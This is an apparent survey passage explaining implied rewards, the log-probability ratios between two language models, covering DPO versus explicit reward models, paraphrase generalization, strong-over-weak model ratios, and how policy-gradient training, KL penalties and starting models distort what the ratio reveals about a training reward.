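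Some researchers derive a reward from a single model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes work that treats a model's training text as near-perfect behavior and computes an "endogenous reward" from its logits. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) warns that rewarding a model's own confidence favors trivial text, and instead combines the probabilities of a specialist model and a generalist one. Comparing two models also helps IR³ avoid this problem, because text that both models assign the same probability gets no credit.

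A developer who has the training reward can study it more directly. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, a method that describes a reward in plain language using the reward's scores and the answers from a series of models saved during training. A language model reads the answers whose rewards the current description explains worst and proposes additional objectives, such as longer responses. The method adds the objective that most improves the fit, then repeats.

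They then trained new models on the described objectives. These models scored more than 90% as high on the original reward as models trained on it directly. That figure doesn't subtract the starting model's score, so it can exaggerate success. If training directly on the original reward raised the score from 0.8 to 1.0, a new model that reached 0.9 would count as 90% despite making only half the gain.

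Obj-Disco needs no labelled examples of hacking. On a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, it found an undesirable objective, such as greater willingness to discuss illegal acts, in 59% of 34 trials. A simpler method, prompting a language model to list all the objectives at once, found none. When Chen and colleagues gave Obj-Disco only the first and last models, it often did worse, and it found the undesirable behavior in one of four trials instead of three. The intermediate models apparently contain useful information that comparing only two models misses.

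## How well implied rewards rank answers

The log-probability ratio of two models shows exactly which answers training made more likely, but it may poorly rank answers that played no part in training. For example, a model that has learned to say "yes" instead of "no" may be no more likely than before to say "certainly". To test the ranking, researchers collect pairs of answers in which people, or a trusted model, preferred one to the other. They then count how often the preferred answer has the higher implied reward, compared with the half that guessing would get right.

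*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares explicit reward models with the rewards implied by DPO, which fits the ratio to human choices. Both were trained on the same preference data, starting from two Gemma models and Mistral 7B. On new pairs from the training dataset, they were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, though the gap was not large. Across five settings with changed data, the accuracy of the implied rewards dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

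Small differences in accuracy can matter when a developer trains a model on the resulting labels. Lin and colleagues started with a DPO-trained Gemma 2B that won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. They had it write new answers, used either an explicit reward model or the implied reward to label the better ones, and trained it again. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and 11.1% with the implied reward's.

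Chen and colleagues, who also trained models on their own implied rewards, report results competitive with those from explicit reward models trained on the same data. To get these results, they added a length penalty to the raw ratio. They also mixed in some of the original preference data because they consider the implied reward an imperfect proxy for human preferences.

Explicit reward models make mistakes too. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, an explicit model that Skywork built on Qwen3 8B chose correctly in 70% of pairs.

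### The same opinion in other words

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, by Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), investigates where the difference comes from. For each comparison, the researchers trained both kinds of reward from the same language model, with the same preference pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss. Only the way of computing the reward differed. The explicit models used the formula

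$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the list of internal values that the model computes after reading the prompt and the whole answer, and $u$ is a list of learned weights. The explicit reward is the sum of those values weighted by $u$. The implied reward comes from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

In the simplest test, each prompt was a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained the rewards to score agreement higher. They then tested the rewards on paraphrases.

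| | Agrees | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Training answers | "A truthful reply is yes" | "Considering the statement, I say no" |
| | "In my view, the answer is sure" | "My judgement: never" |
| Paraphrases | "My response would be certainly" | "I lean toward nope" |

Explicit reward models and implied rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly, even for statements they had not seen in training. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still right every time, while the implied rewards were right about 2% of the time. These are averages over four small models, with three training runs each. Changing the learning rate or $\beta$ made little difference.

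A score of 2% is much worse than guessing and means the implied rewards almost always ranked the answers in the wrong order. The cause may be the word "My", which began half of the disagreeing answers in training and both of the agreeing paraphrases. If training made "My" less likely as an opening, it would lower the implied reward of "My response would be certainly", whatever its meaning. Razin and colleagues don't report the ratios of individual tokens, so this explanation is untested.

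The test also used only two paraphrases on each side, and they differed only at the end. It therefore repeated nearly the same comparison many times, so 2% is not an estimate of how implied rewards handle paraphrases in general. The result does show that an answer's wording can outweigh its meaning.

### Why one wording can rise while another falls

The researchers trace the problem to the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model. To simplify the algebra, they assume that training changes only the last layer. In a language model, this output layer has a separate list of weights for each token. A token's logit is the sum of the model's internal values, weighted by that token's list.

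Suppose a model answers a question with one of four words, and training teaches it to prefer "yes" to "no". For this pair, the gradient changes the output weights for "yes" and "no" but not for the other two words. The table shows what happens if training raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers the logit of "no" by 1.

| Answer | Before | After | Implied reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.400 | 0.726 | +0.60 |
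| Certainly | 0.200 | 0.134 | −0.40 |
| No | 0.300 | 0.074 | −1.40 |
| Nope | 0.100 | 0.067 | −0.40 |

"Certainly" means the same as "yes", but its implied reward is negative. Its logit hasn't changed, but probabilities must add up to one, so it loses probability as "yes" gains. "Nope" loses probability by the same factor, so the two words have the same implied reward, although training has made the model favor agreement.

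An explicit reward model behaves differently. After one training step on the same pair, its reward for a new answer $\bar y$ changes in proportion to

$$h(x,\bar y)\cdot\big[h(x,\text{yes}) - h(x,\text{no})\big]$$

If the model represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes", this number is positive and the reward for "certainly" rises. If it represents "nope" much as it represents "no", the reward for "nope" falls. Because the formula uses the model's representations rather than the words themselves, an explicit model can score words that weren't in its training data.

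For longer answers, the change in the implied reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient. Let $v$ be the new answer's token and $w$ the training answer's token. Let $p$ be the model's next-token probabilities in the new answer's context and $q$ those in the training answer's context. The coefficient is

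$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[v = w] - q(v) - p(w) + \sum_u p(u)\,q(u)$$

Terms from the preferred answer count positively and terms from the rejected answer count negatively. If the two tokens are the same, $\rho$ is positive. Raising the probability of the preferred answer then also raises that of the new one when the contexts are similar. If the tokens differ, $\rho$ can be negative, especially when each token would be likely in the other's place.

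In the four-word example, all the contexts are the same. At the start of training, the coefficient for "certainly" and the preferred answer "yes" is 0 − 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.3. The term for the rejected answer "no" adds 0.2, for a total of −0.1. For "nope", the two terms are −0.2 and +0.1, which also add up to −0.1. Good synonyms compete strongly for the same place in a sentence, so rewarding one wording can reduce the probability of another.

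### What the theorem assumes

Razin and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an implied reward is no better than guessing when the test answers are single tokens that never appeared as answers in training. As above, they assume that training changes only the last layer. They also assume that all the training answers are one token long, both kinds of reward can fit the training pairs perfectly, the learning rate is small enough, and the reference model is the model from before training.

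When both answers are unseen tokens, the implied reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% throughout training. Training never changes the output weights of these tokens, so any two of them, such as "certainly" and "nope", always have equal rewards for the same prompt, and the researchers count a tie as half right.

The explicit model has no such limit, but the theorem guarantees only that, after enough training, it correctly ranks every new pair that a particular straight-line boundary ranks correctly. That boundary separates the preferred and rejected training answers by the widest margin in the space of internal values. An explicit reward can also fail if the model doesn't represent words with similar meanings in similar ways.

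Real training usually breaks these assumptions by changing every layer and using longer answers. The researchers' own experiments did both, so the theorem doesn't directly explain the 2% accuracy on paraphrases. It explains why an implied reward might learn nothing about an unseen word, but a complete reversal of the ranking requires something more, such as words that the new answers share with the wrong side of the training data.

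The researchers also tested two other explanations for the difference between implied and explicit rewards. The first was that an implied reward depends on the model's internal values at every token, while an explicit reward normally uses only those at the end. However, an explicit model that averaged these values over the whole answer still behaved like an explicit model. The second was that an implied reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability, but an implied reward without the reference model still behaved like an implied one.

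A third kind of reward model is trained to answer whether a response is correct, and the probability it gives to "Yes" is the reward. These models performed much like the explicit ones and ranked the agreeing and disagreeing paraphrases perfectly, which shows that using probabilities is not a problem in itself. They score every answer by the probability of the same word, so synonyms in the answer do not compete for probability.

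### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues then ran larger tests with six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each. They trained the rewards on either 2,000 pairs of chat answers from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs of answers to math problems from RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the chat answers for testing. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand, and 39 had kept the original meaning. The table gives average accuracies.

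| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same answers, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | The same answers in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | The same answers in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench programming | 75.4% | 83.0% |
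| Math | New RewardMATH answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | RewardBench math | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat answers | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Math | RewardBench programming | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit models were more accurate than the implied rewards on the paraphrases and translations, but they were also more accurate on the original chat answers. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implied rewards. Translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for the explicit models and 3.0 for the implied rewards. The implied rewards started closer to chance, so their accuracy had less room to fall, but the chat results still don't clearly show that the implied rewards are more sensitive to wording.

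Razin and colleagues argue that the new chat answers also tested wording, because they resembled the training answers but used different words. That would explain why the implied rewards did worse from the start. But Lin and colleagues had found almost no difference on new answers from the training dataset. The small training set may be part of the reason, since more wording is unfamiliar to a model trained on fewer answers.

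The math results give stronger support. After training on one set of math answers, both the explicit reward models and the implied rewards ranked new answers from that set almost perfectly. On math answers from another source, the explicit models got 98.8% right, while the implied rewards did about as well as guessing.

The order reversed for some changes of subject. After training on chat, the implied rewards did much better than the explicit models on RewardBench's math pairs and moderately better on its programming pairs. After training on math, they also did better on programming, but both kinds scored slightly below 50% on chat, no better than guessing. Razin and colleagues do not explain why implied rewards sometimes do better on a new subject.

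These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who found that explicit models nearly always did better on other datasets, which covered chat, instructions and summaries. They left programming and reasoning for later work.

### Recognizing answers a model cannot produce

One earlier explanation for the weakness of implied rewards was that the same model must both recognize and write good answers. An explicit reward model only has to recognize them, but raising an answer's implied reward also makes the model more likely to write it. If good answers are harder to write than to recognize, an implied reward should be harder to learn than an explicit one.

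Razin and colleagues tested this idea with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route can be very hard in a large network, but checking a proposed one is easy because one only has to confirm that each step follows an existing link.

Researchers gave Pythia 1B, a small language model, descriptions of ten-point networks and trained it on 1,000 pairs, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new pairs, the implied reward ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. But the same trained model never produced a valid route when asked to write one for each network, including those from training.

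An implied reward can rank answers perfectly even when the model rarely writes a valid one, because the reward depends on how much a probability has changed, not on its size. Suppose a model gives valid routes a total probability of one in a billion. Training doubles the probability of each valid route and keeps the probabilities of invalid routes in the same proportions to each other. With $\beta = 1$, every valid route then has an implied reward about 0.69 higher than every invalid one, so the ranking is perfect. The model would still write a valid route only about once in 500 million attempts.

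The researchers prove that, in general, an implied reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if training raises the total probability of correct answers by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. The experiment shows that training can find a model that recognizes valid routes far better than it writes them.

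The experiment doesn't show that training left the model's ability to write routes unchanged. The researchers drew one answer for each of 1,200 networks in each of three training runs, and none of the 3,600 answers was a valid route. That result is consistent with a success rate as high as about 1 in 1,200, which is far higher than the 1 in 181,440 chance that a random ordering of the ten points would follow the one route each network is sure to contain.

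The experiment shows that the ratio of two models' probabilities can contain information that is absent from their answers. An auditor who read only this model's answers would have no reason to think it could recognize a valid route. To use the ratio, however, the auditor must already have a valid route and an invalid one to compare.

### Rewards from existing models

A pair of models defines an implied reward even if neither was trained to predict human choices. In *CDR*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such pairs can rank answers. Their reward, which they call a density ratio, is the log-probability ratio of a stronger model to a weaker one from the same family.

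The models tested included ten based on Llama 3 8B and eleven based on Mistral 7B. Some were only pretrained or had only SFT after that, while others had also received one of many kinds of preference training. Several of these preference training methods do not use a reference model, so the theory behind DPO gives no reason to expect the ratios from models trained with them to match human preferences.

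Xu and colleagues measured each model's alignment with human preferences by its score on ArenaHard, a test in which another model judges answers to difficult user questions. They also measured how accurately each ratio ranked the answers on RewardBench. Accuracy rose with the difference between the two models' ArenaHard scores and was about 50% when the difference was near zero. They call this the "strong-over-weak hypothesis".

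The 221 reported pairs overstate the amount of evidence, because ten Llama models and eleven Mistral models make only 100 distinct pairs within the two families. Since 221 equals 10² + 11², the count apparently includes every pair in both orders and each model paired with itself. Swapping two models reverses every ranking, so a ratio that is right 77% of the time becomes right 23% of the time. A model paired with itself gives every answer a reward of zero. Part of the upward trend and part of the result near 50% therefore follow arithmetically from including these extra pairs.

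The hypothesis still led to a useful prediction about models trained by several rounds of DPO. In theory, the log ratio between each model and its predecessor should match the preferences used in that round. But using the pretrained or SFT model as the weaker model gave much better rankings. In the Mistral series, the last round raised the ArenaHard score only from 15.5 to 16.7, while the pretrained model had scored 0. Since log ratios add along a chain of models, a comparison with the pretrained model includes the changes from every stage, and the last round contributes only a small part.

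But a wider gap doesn't always help. The next table gives RewardBench accuracies for another series of Mistral models. "DPO over SFT" means the log ratio of the DPO-trained model to the SFT model. RM-Mistral-7B and ArmoRM are explicit reward models.

| Reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT over pretrained | 79.6% | 65.6% | 52.8% | 70.0% | 67.0% |
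| DPO over pretrained | 89.9% | 65.6% | 62.8% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| DPO over SFT | 92.2% | 60.5% | 82.4% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| DPO over SFT, with instructions | 93.9% | 56.8% | 91.0% | 88.0% | 82.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 96.6% | 60.5% | 87.0% | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ArmoRM | 96.9% | 76.8% | 90.5% | 97.3% | 90.4% |

Here the SFT model was a better basis for comparison than the pretrained model. (The four scores for DPO over pretrained average 72.6%, not the 71.9% given in the paper, but the order is the same with either figure.) The difference was largest in safety, where the change from SFT ranked answers little better than guessing, so adding it to the change from DPO made the ranking worse. The choice of pair therefore depends on what each stage of training taught, as well as on the overall difference in quality.

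The version with instructions puts guidance and examples into both models' prompts before computing the ratio. A separate model selects the guidance based on whether the question concerns safety, programming and math, or ordinary chat. The instructions raised overall accuracy above RM-Mistral-7B's, the best explicit model of its class. But Xu and colleagues wrote them specifically for RewardBench's categories, so the improvement may be smaller on other tests.

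When asked with the same instructions to judge the answers directly, the stronger, DPO-trained model scored 50%, no better than chance. The ratio of the two models' probabilities still ranked the answers well. As in the Hamiltonian cycle experiment, the ratio contained information that the model's own answers did not show.

Xu and colleagues also tested a single model, using the ratio of each answer's probabilities with and without safety instructions in the prompt. This ratio scored 82.3% on safety but only 50% to 58% in the other categories, where it was of little use.

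Finally, they used the ratios to label training data for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Labels from the DPO-over-SFT ratio, without instructions, raised the model's ArenaHard win rate from 22.3% to 34.6%, while labels from the SFT-over-pretrained ratio raised it only to 23.5%. Labels from ArmoRM, an explicit reward model, raised it to 30.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, however, the ArmoRM labels led to a much higher win rate than the DPO-over-SFT labels, 55.2% compared with 39.9%. A ratio between existing models can therefore provide useful labels, but whether it matches a good explicit reward model depends on the test.

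*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also uses the ratio of an aligned model to its reference in place of an explicit reward.

Xu and colleagues measured how often the implied rewards of many pairs of related models agreed with human preferences, without examining which values those rewards favored. Christian and colleagues later looked for those values, including in models from different companies, but did not test whether the implied rewards could rank full answers. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically analyzed the implied reward of two existing models before them, which is too broad a claim given Xu and colleagues' earlier work.

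### Testing several wordings

When a word has a high implied reward, the second model may favor the idea behind it or just the word. In the four-word example, someone who looked only at "certainly" would conclude that training had discouraged agreement. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the answers with the same meaning before computing the ratio:

$$\log\frac{0.726 + 0.134}{0.400 + 0.200} = +0.36, \qquad \log\frac{0.074 + 0.067}{0.300 + 0.100} = -1.05$$

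The combined ratios show that the model has become more likely to agree. Shifts in probability between synonyms no longer affect the result.

The most common wording can dominate a sum over several wordings, so the ratio for each wording is still worth checking. If "freedom", "liberty" and "independence" all become more likely, a preference for the idea is a reasonable explanation. If "freedom" becomes more likely while the others become less likely, the two models may differ only in word choice.

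The comparison between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B passes a limited version of this test. The tokens "Free" and "Lib" had positive mixture-weighted scores, as "Freedom" did. The scores for lower-case "love" and a Chinese word for love were negative, like the score for "Love", but very close to zero. The separate analyses of agency and communion words provide broader support because they cover dozens of nouns.

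The planted preference for authority hasn't passed the same test. The average score rose for a list of authority words, but the list included the ten planted words, so the average doesn't show whether any other authority word became more likely. Reporting the other words separately would show whether the model had learned a wider preference or only those ten answers.

Christian and colleagues varied the question, but that doesn't show whether the models would favor the same value in a full sentence. To test this, an auditor could compare "Being able to choose how you live" with "Having people who care about you", which express freedom and love without using either word. The auditor would need several such pairs, with similar lengths and varied openings, so that a shared first word could not decide the result, as "My" may have done.

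Scoring complete answers is also safer than scoring their beginnings. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns that models that judge reasoning step by step are trained to fit the total ratio of a whole answer to whether the answer is correct, but developers then use the ratio to score unfinished answers. A reward that ranks complete answers correctly may therefore be unreliable partway through.

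## When the implied reward is not the reward used in training

An implied reward can rank answers well and still have little to do with how the second model came about. Any two models that can write the same texts have one, so finding it is not evidence that a reward shaped either model. An implied reward exists even when the models differ only in temperature, a setting in many programs that run language models. Halving the temperature squares the probability of every next token before rescaling. Three one-word answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then have probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The log ratios of the new probabilities to the old are +0.27, −0.43 and −1.53, which form a valid implied reward even though no training took place.

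Even when the implied reward is not the reward used in training, the ratio still describes the change accurately, and a researcher can test any claim about a training goal by making predictions from it. The researcher first uses one set of prompts to work out a short description of the reward, such as "shorter answers are better". The description should then predict the log ratios on other prompts. Training the reference model on the description should also produce much of the second model's behavior, which is how Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin checked the objectives that Obj-Disco found. Training the reference model on the whole implied reward would not test the claim, because the algebra guarantees that the best result is the second model.

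Passing the test shows that the description is a good summary, but not that anyone used it as a reward. In the temperature example, the description "answers the first model already favored are better" predicts every log ratio exactly.

For some other kinds of model, such a reward may not exist. A diffusion model generates an image or a plan by removing noise in small steps, and at each step it outputs a direction of change instead of a probability. The difference between two models' directions need not be the slope of any reward function. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2023) gives conditions under which a "relative reward function" of two diffusion models exists and is unique. This problem does not arise for language models, because they provide probabilities directly.

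### Imitating examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most common kind of training that uses no reward. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A developer who doesn't care which answer the model gives fine-tunes it on examples split evenly between them. If training succeeds, both probabilities become 0.5, and the log ratios are

$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} = -0.59, \qquad \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} = +1.61$$

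The implied reward strongly favors the second answer, although the developer was indifferent. In general, a model that has fully learned its training data has a log ratio of $\log p_{\text{data}} - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so an answer can have a high implied reward merely because the reference model seldom gave it. If the reference model had assigned the two answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the same data would have produced the same final model, but the log ratios would have been +0.51 and −0.34. The implied reward would then have favored the first answer, although the developer was still indifferent.

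SFT sometimes does reflect a preference. Developers often have the reference model write many answers, keep the good ones and fine-tune the model on those. If they keep answer $y$ with probability $a(y)$, the training data is distributed in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,a(y)$, and the log ratio is $\log a(y)$ plus a constant. If the reference model splits 0.9/0.1 between two answers, a developer who keeps one in nine copies of the first and every copy of the second gets an even split. The log ratios are again −0.59 and +1.61, but this time the gap of 2.20, or $\log 9$, measures the developer's preference exactly.

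The pair of models is the same in both stories, so an auditor can't determine which story is true by comparing the models. The auditor would have to find out how the developers chose the examples.

### Policy gradients without a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning does use a reward, but the implied reward can still distort it. REINFORCE, the algorithm from which PPO and many newer methods derive, has the model write responses and then raises or lowers their probabilities according to the rewards. In the simplest case, every response has its own logit, and there is no KL penalty. The average change in a response's logit is then proportional to

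$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The bracket is the response's advantage. The factor $\pi(y)$ appears because the program can learn only from responses that the model writes, and it writes common ones more often.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.24 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.18 |
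| C | 0.1 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.06 |

B and C have the same reward, but B's logit rises three times as much as C's. Ranking responses by logit change gives the same order as ranking them by implied reward, so an auditor would conclude that training favored B over C.

Further training makes the error worse. The next table shows the same three responses over many very small steps, until the wrong answer, A, has almost disappeared.

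| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Implied reward of B | Implied reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.575 | 0.125 | +0.65 | +0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.800 | 0.100 | +0.98 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.950 | 0.040 | +1.15 | −0.93 |

C's probability rises at first, but B's rises faster and eventually grows at C's expense. By the end, C has a negative implied reward even though it always earned the highest available reward. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy would have kept B three times as likely as C throughout. If A's probability were 0.01, B and C would have probabilities of 0.74 and 0.25, and both would have an implied reward of +0.91.

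The distortion can also rank a worse answer above a better one. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1, the second-best has a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 0.9, and a bad one has a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 0. The first training step changes their logits in proportion to +0.088, +0.136 and −0.224, so the second-best answer's logit rises most.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this kind of mismatch can become extreme. In their example, the base model needs at most six attempts, on average, to produce a best answer. REINFORCE then makes the best answer exponentially less likely before eventually recovering it, while the average reward rises throughout. An auditor who compared the base model with a version saved partway through training would find a very negative implied reward for the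 answer with the highest real reward.

The proof also covers training with a KL penalty. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the highest possible reward, and a weak penalty has little effect until coverage has collapsed. The formula that links rewards to log ratios describes the model at the end of successful training, so training with a KL penalty doesn't guarantee that the formula applies to a particular saved model.

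### An update that keeps equal rewards equal

The distortion comes from the size of each update, which depends on a response's current probability. An idealized method called the natural gradient removes that dependence by measuring each step by how much it changes the model's probabilities instead of its parameters. When every response has its own logit, the factor $\pi(y)$ cancels, and the logit changes in the first table become proportional to −0.4, +0.6 and +0.6. Each step multiplies a response's probability by $\exp(\eta r)$ and rescales, where $\eta$ is the step size. After $T$ steps,

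$$\pi_T(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(\eta T\, r(y)\big)$$

This is the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with $\beta = 1/(\eta T)$. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as adding a penalty. Training for 20 steps with a step size of 0.1 gives the same policy as a penalty with $\beta = 0.5$. A, B and C have probabilities of 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21, and the implied rewards of B and C are both +0.73. An auditor could recover the original reward from these models, up to the usual constant and scale, even though the developer never used a KL penalty.

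Real networks don't have a separate logit for each response. Many responses share the same weights, so raising one also moves others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how models narrow down to a few strategies during reinforcement learning, derives an equation for this. Leaving out noise and one further weighting factor, it gives

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_i) \approx \eta\sum_j \pi(y_j)\,K_{ij}\,A_j$$

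Here $A_j$ is the advantage of response $j$, and $K_{ij}$ measures how strongly an update on response $j$ affects response $i$. If each response affects only itself, B and C in the first table get 0.18 and 0.06 as before. If an update on either one affects both equally, each gets 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24, and the distortion disappears. Implied rewards should therefore be more reliable for answers that the model treats as versions of the same thing than for answers it produces in unrelated ways.

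### What current recipes do with the reference model

An auditor can't assume a standard training recipe, because there isn't one. Huang and colleagues note that the developers of leading open models don't even agree on which objective to optimize. Some drop the KL penalty. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed it in *DAPO*, an open recipe for training models to reason, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway.

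In *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the KL penalty, using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. With their added method, the version trained without the penalty did best when given one attempt at a problem, and the version trained with it did best when given many. They also report that a KL penalty normally lowers success over many attempts, so the penalty did not simply preserve variety.

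To study which parts of the network produce the improvement, Tan and colleagues average $\log\pi(y^*) - \log\pi_0(y^*)$ over verified correct answers $y^*$, where $\pi_0$ is the base model. They call this average the "reward flux" and point out that DPO's implicit reward has the same form. It is the average implied reward of correct answers, with $\beta = 1$. It measures how much more likely correct answers have become, whether or not training used a KL penalty, but it can be read as the training reward only if training used the penalty or something equivalent.

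Other developers keep the penalty but move the reference. Huang and colleagues cite ProRL and DeepSeek's recipes as examples of resetting the reference model to a recent version of the policy during training. If each round reached its optimum with the same reward and $\beta$, then after $K$ rounds

$$\pi_K(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\exp\big(K\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Five rounds with $\beta = 0.5$, with the reference reset to the current model after each round, give the same model as one round with $\beta = 0.1$. Resets therefore change only the scale of the implied reward if the auditor compares the final model with the original one. Comparing it with the last reference would cover only the last round.

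The resets are meant to allow a strong penalty in each round, which makes the round an easier problem. Huang and colleagues prove that this method avoids the collapse in coverage for a simplified class of models. It should also make the implied reward more faithful, because each round gets closer to the optimum that the formula assumes, though they do not test this.

The methods behind Moonshot's Kimi models come closest to the theory. In each round, they fit the implied reward directly by minimizing the squared error between $\beta$ times the log ratio of the new policy to the current reference and the reward minus a baseline. The match is exact only if the baseline is $\beta\log Z(x)$. One common choice is the average reward, which is never higher than $\beta\log Z(x)$. For A, B and C with $\beta = 0.5$, the average reward is 0.4, while $\beta\log Z$ is 0.63.

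### How the starting model shapes the result

If training always reached the KL-regularized optimum, the log ratios would depend only on the reward, whatever the starting model. Several studies from 2026 examine how far actual training departs from this.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models the spread of behaviors under GRPO with ideas from population genetics. A behavior found in a fraction $\pi$ of responses, with an average advantage of $\bar A$, gains weight in each batch according to

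$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar A$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. This is the same product of probability and advantage that gave B and C unequal increases. If a behavior's reward is $g$ standard deviations above the alternative's, the formula implies that its log-odds change in proportion to $g\,\pi(1-\pi)$. A behavior that starts in 1% of responses therefore gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly, at first, than an equally rewarded one that starts in half of them. An auditor reading the log ratios early in training would greatly underestimate the reward for the rarer behavior.

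The report compared the gains predicted from the SFT model with the gains that reinforcement learning produced across 318 training runs. A behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its frequency afterward, but predictions were more accurate when they also used the behavior's advantage under the reward. Some frequencies changed greatly, so the starting model does not determine the outcome by itself.

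Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the term "rich-get-richer dynamics" for the same effect. When two behaviors have equal reward, training can amplify whichever one the model starts with.

Some of this amplification may have little to do with the content of the answers. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, splits each update into two parts, one of which depends on how similar the model's internal representations of different texts are. These representations are quite similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5 3B, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When the similarities are never negative, this part of an update on a rewarded response gives its largest boost to the token the model has just written, whatever the context. The model mostly writes tokens it already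 favors, so it becomes more confident in them.

In a comparison of two models, this growing confidence would look much like a lower temperature. An auditor can check for it by plotting each answer's log ratio against its log-probability under the reference model. If the points lie close to a rising line, the implied reward contains little beyond the reference model's existing preferences.

Random rewards are an even clearer case. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models on rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, regardless of the answer. On a narrow set of prompts that the base model was already likely to get right, this could reinforce the right answers and improve performance. On a broad set, it made the model's output more random and reduced its abilities. An auditor who compared the base and trained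 models in the first case might wrongly conclude that the developers had rewarded correct mathematics.

The choice of starting point also matters for ordinary rewards. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which versions of a small Qwen programming model received different amounts of SFT and were then trained with GRPO. The version with the best score before GRPO was always the worst one to start from. Its best success rate over ten attempts was 0.325 below that of the most successful starting point, which reached 0.806. With a larger DeepSeek programming model, however, the versions ranked in the same order before and after GRPO. These results show that knowing the reward is not enough to predict the final model. They don't on their own show that the log ratios differed between starting points, since even the ideal policy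 depends on the reference. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) also cites work in which higher scores after SFT did not reliably lead to better results after reinforcement learning.

### Answers that training never samples

The ideal formula multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer, relative to an unrewarded one, by the same factor however rare the answer is. With a reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. But in practice, a program can't reward an answer that the model never writes.

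Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only for producing a particular film line about a box of chocolates. Qwen2 7B, which produced the line about 3.5% of the time before training, made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. Qwen3 1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. Models first trained to avoid the line also failed to learn it, while models first trained to produce it learned quickly.

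If a model never learned the line, the line's implied reward would be near zero or would depend on unrelated changes, even though the developers rewarded nothing else. A low implied reward can therefore mean that training discouraged an answer, that training neither encouraged nor discouraged it, or that the answer never came up in training.

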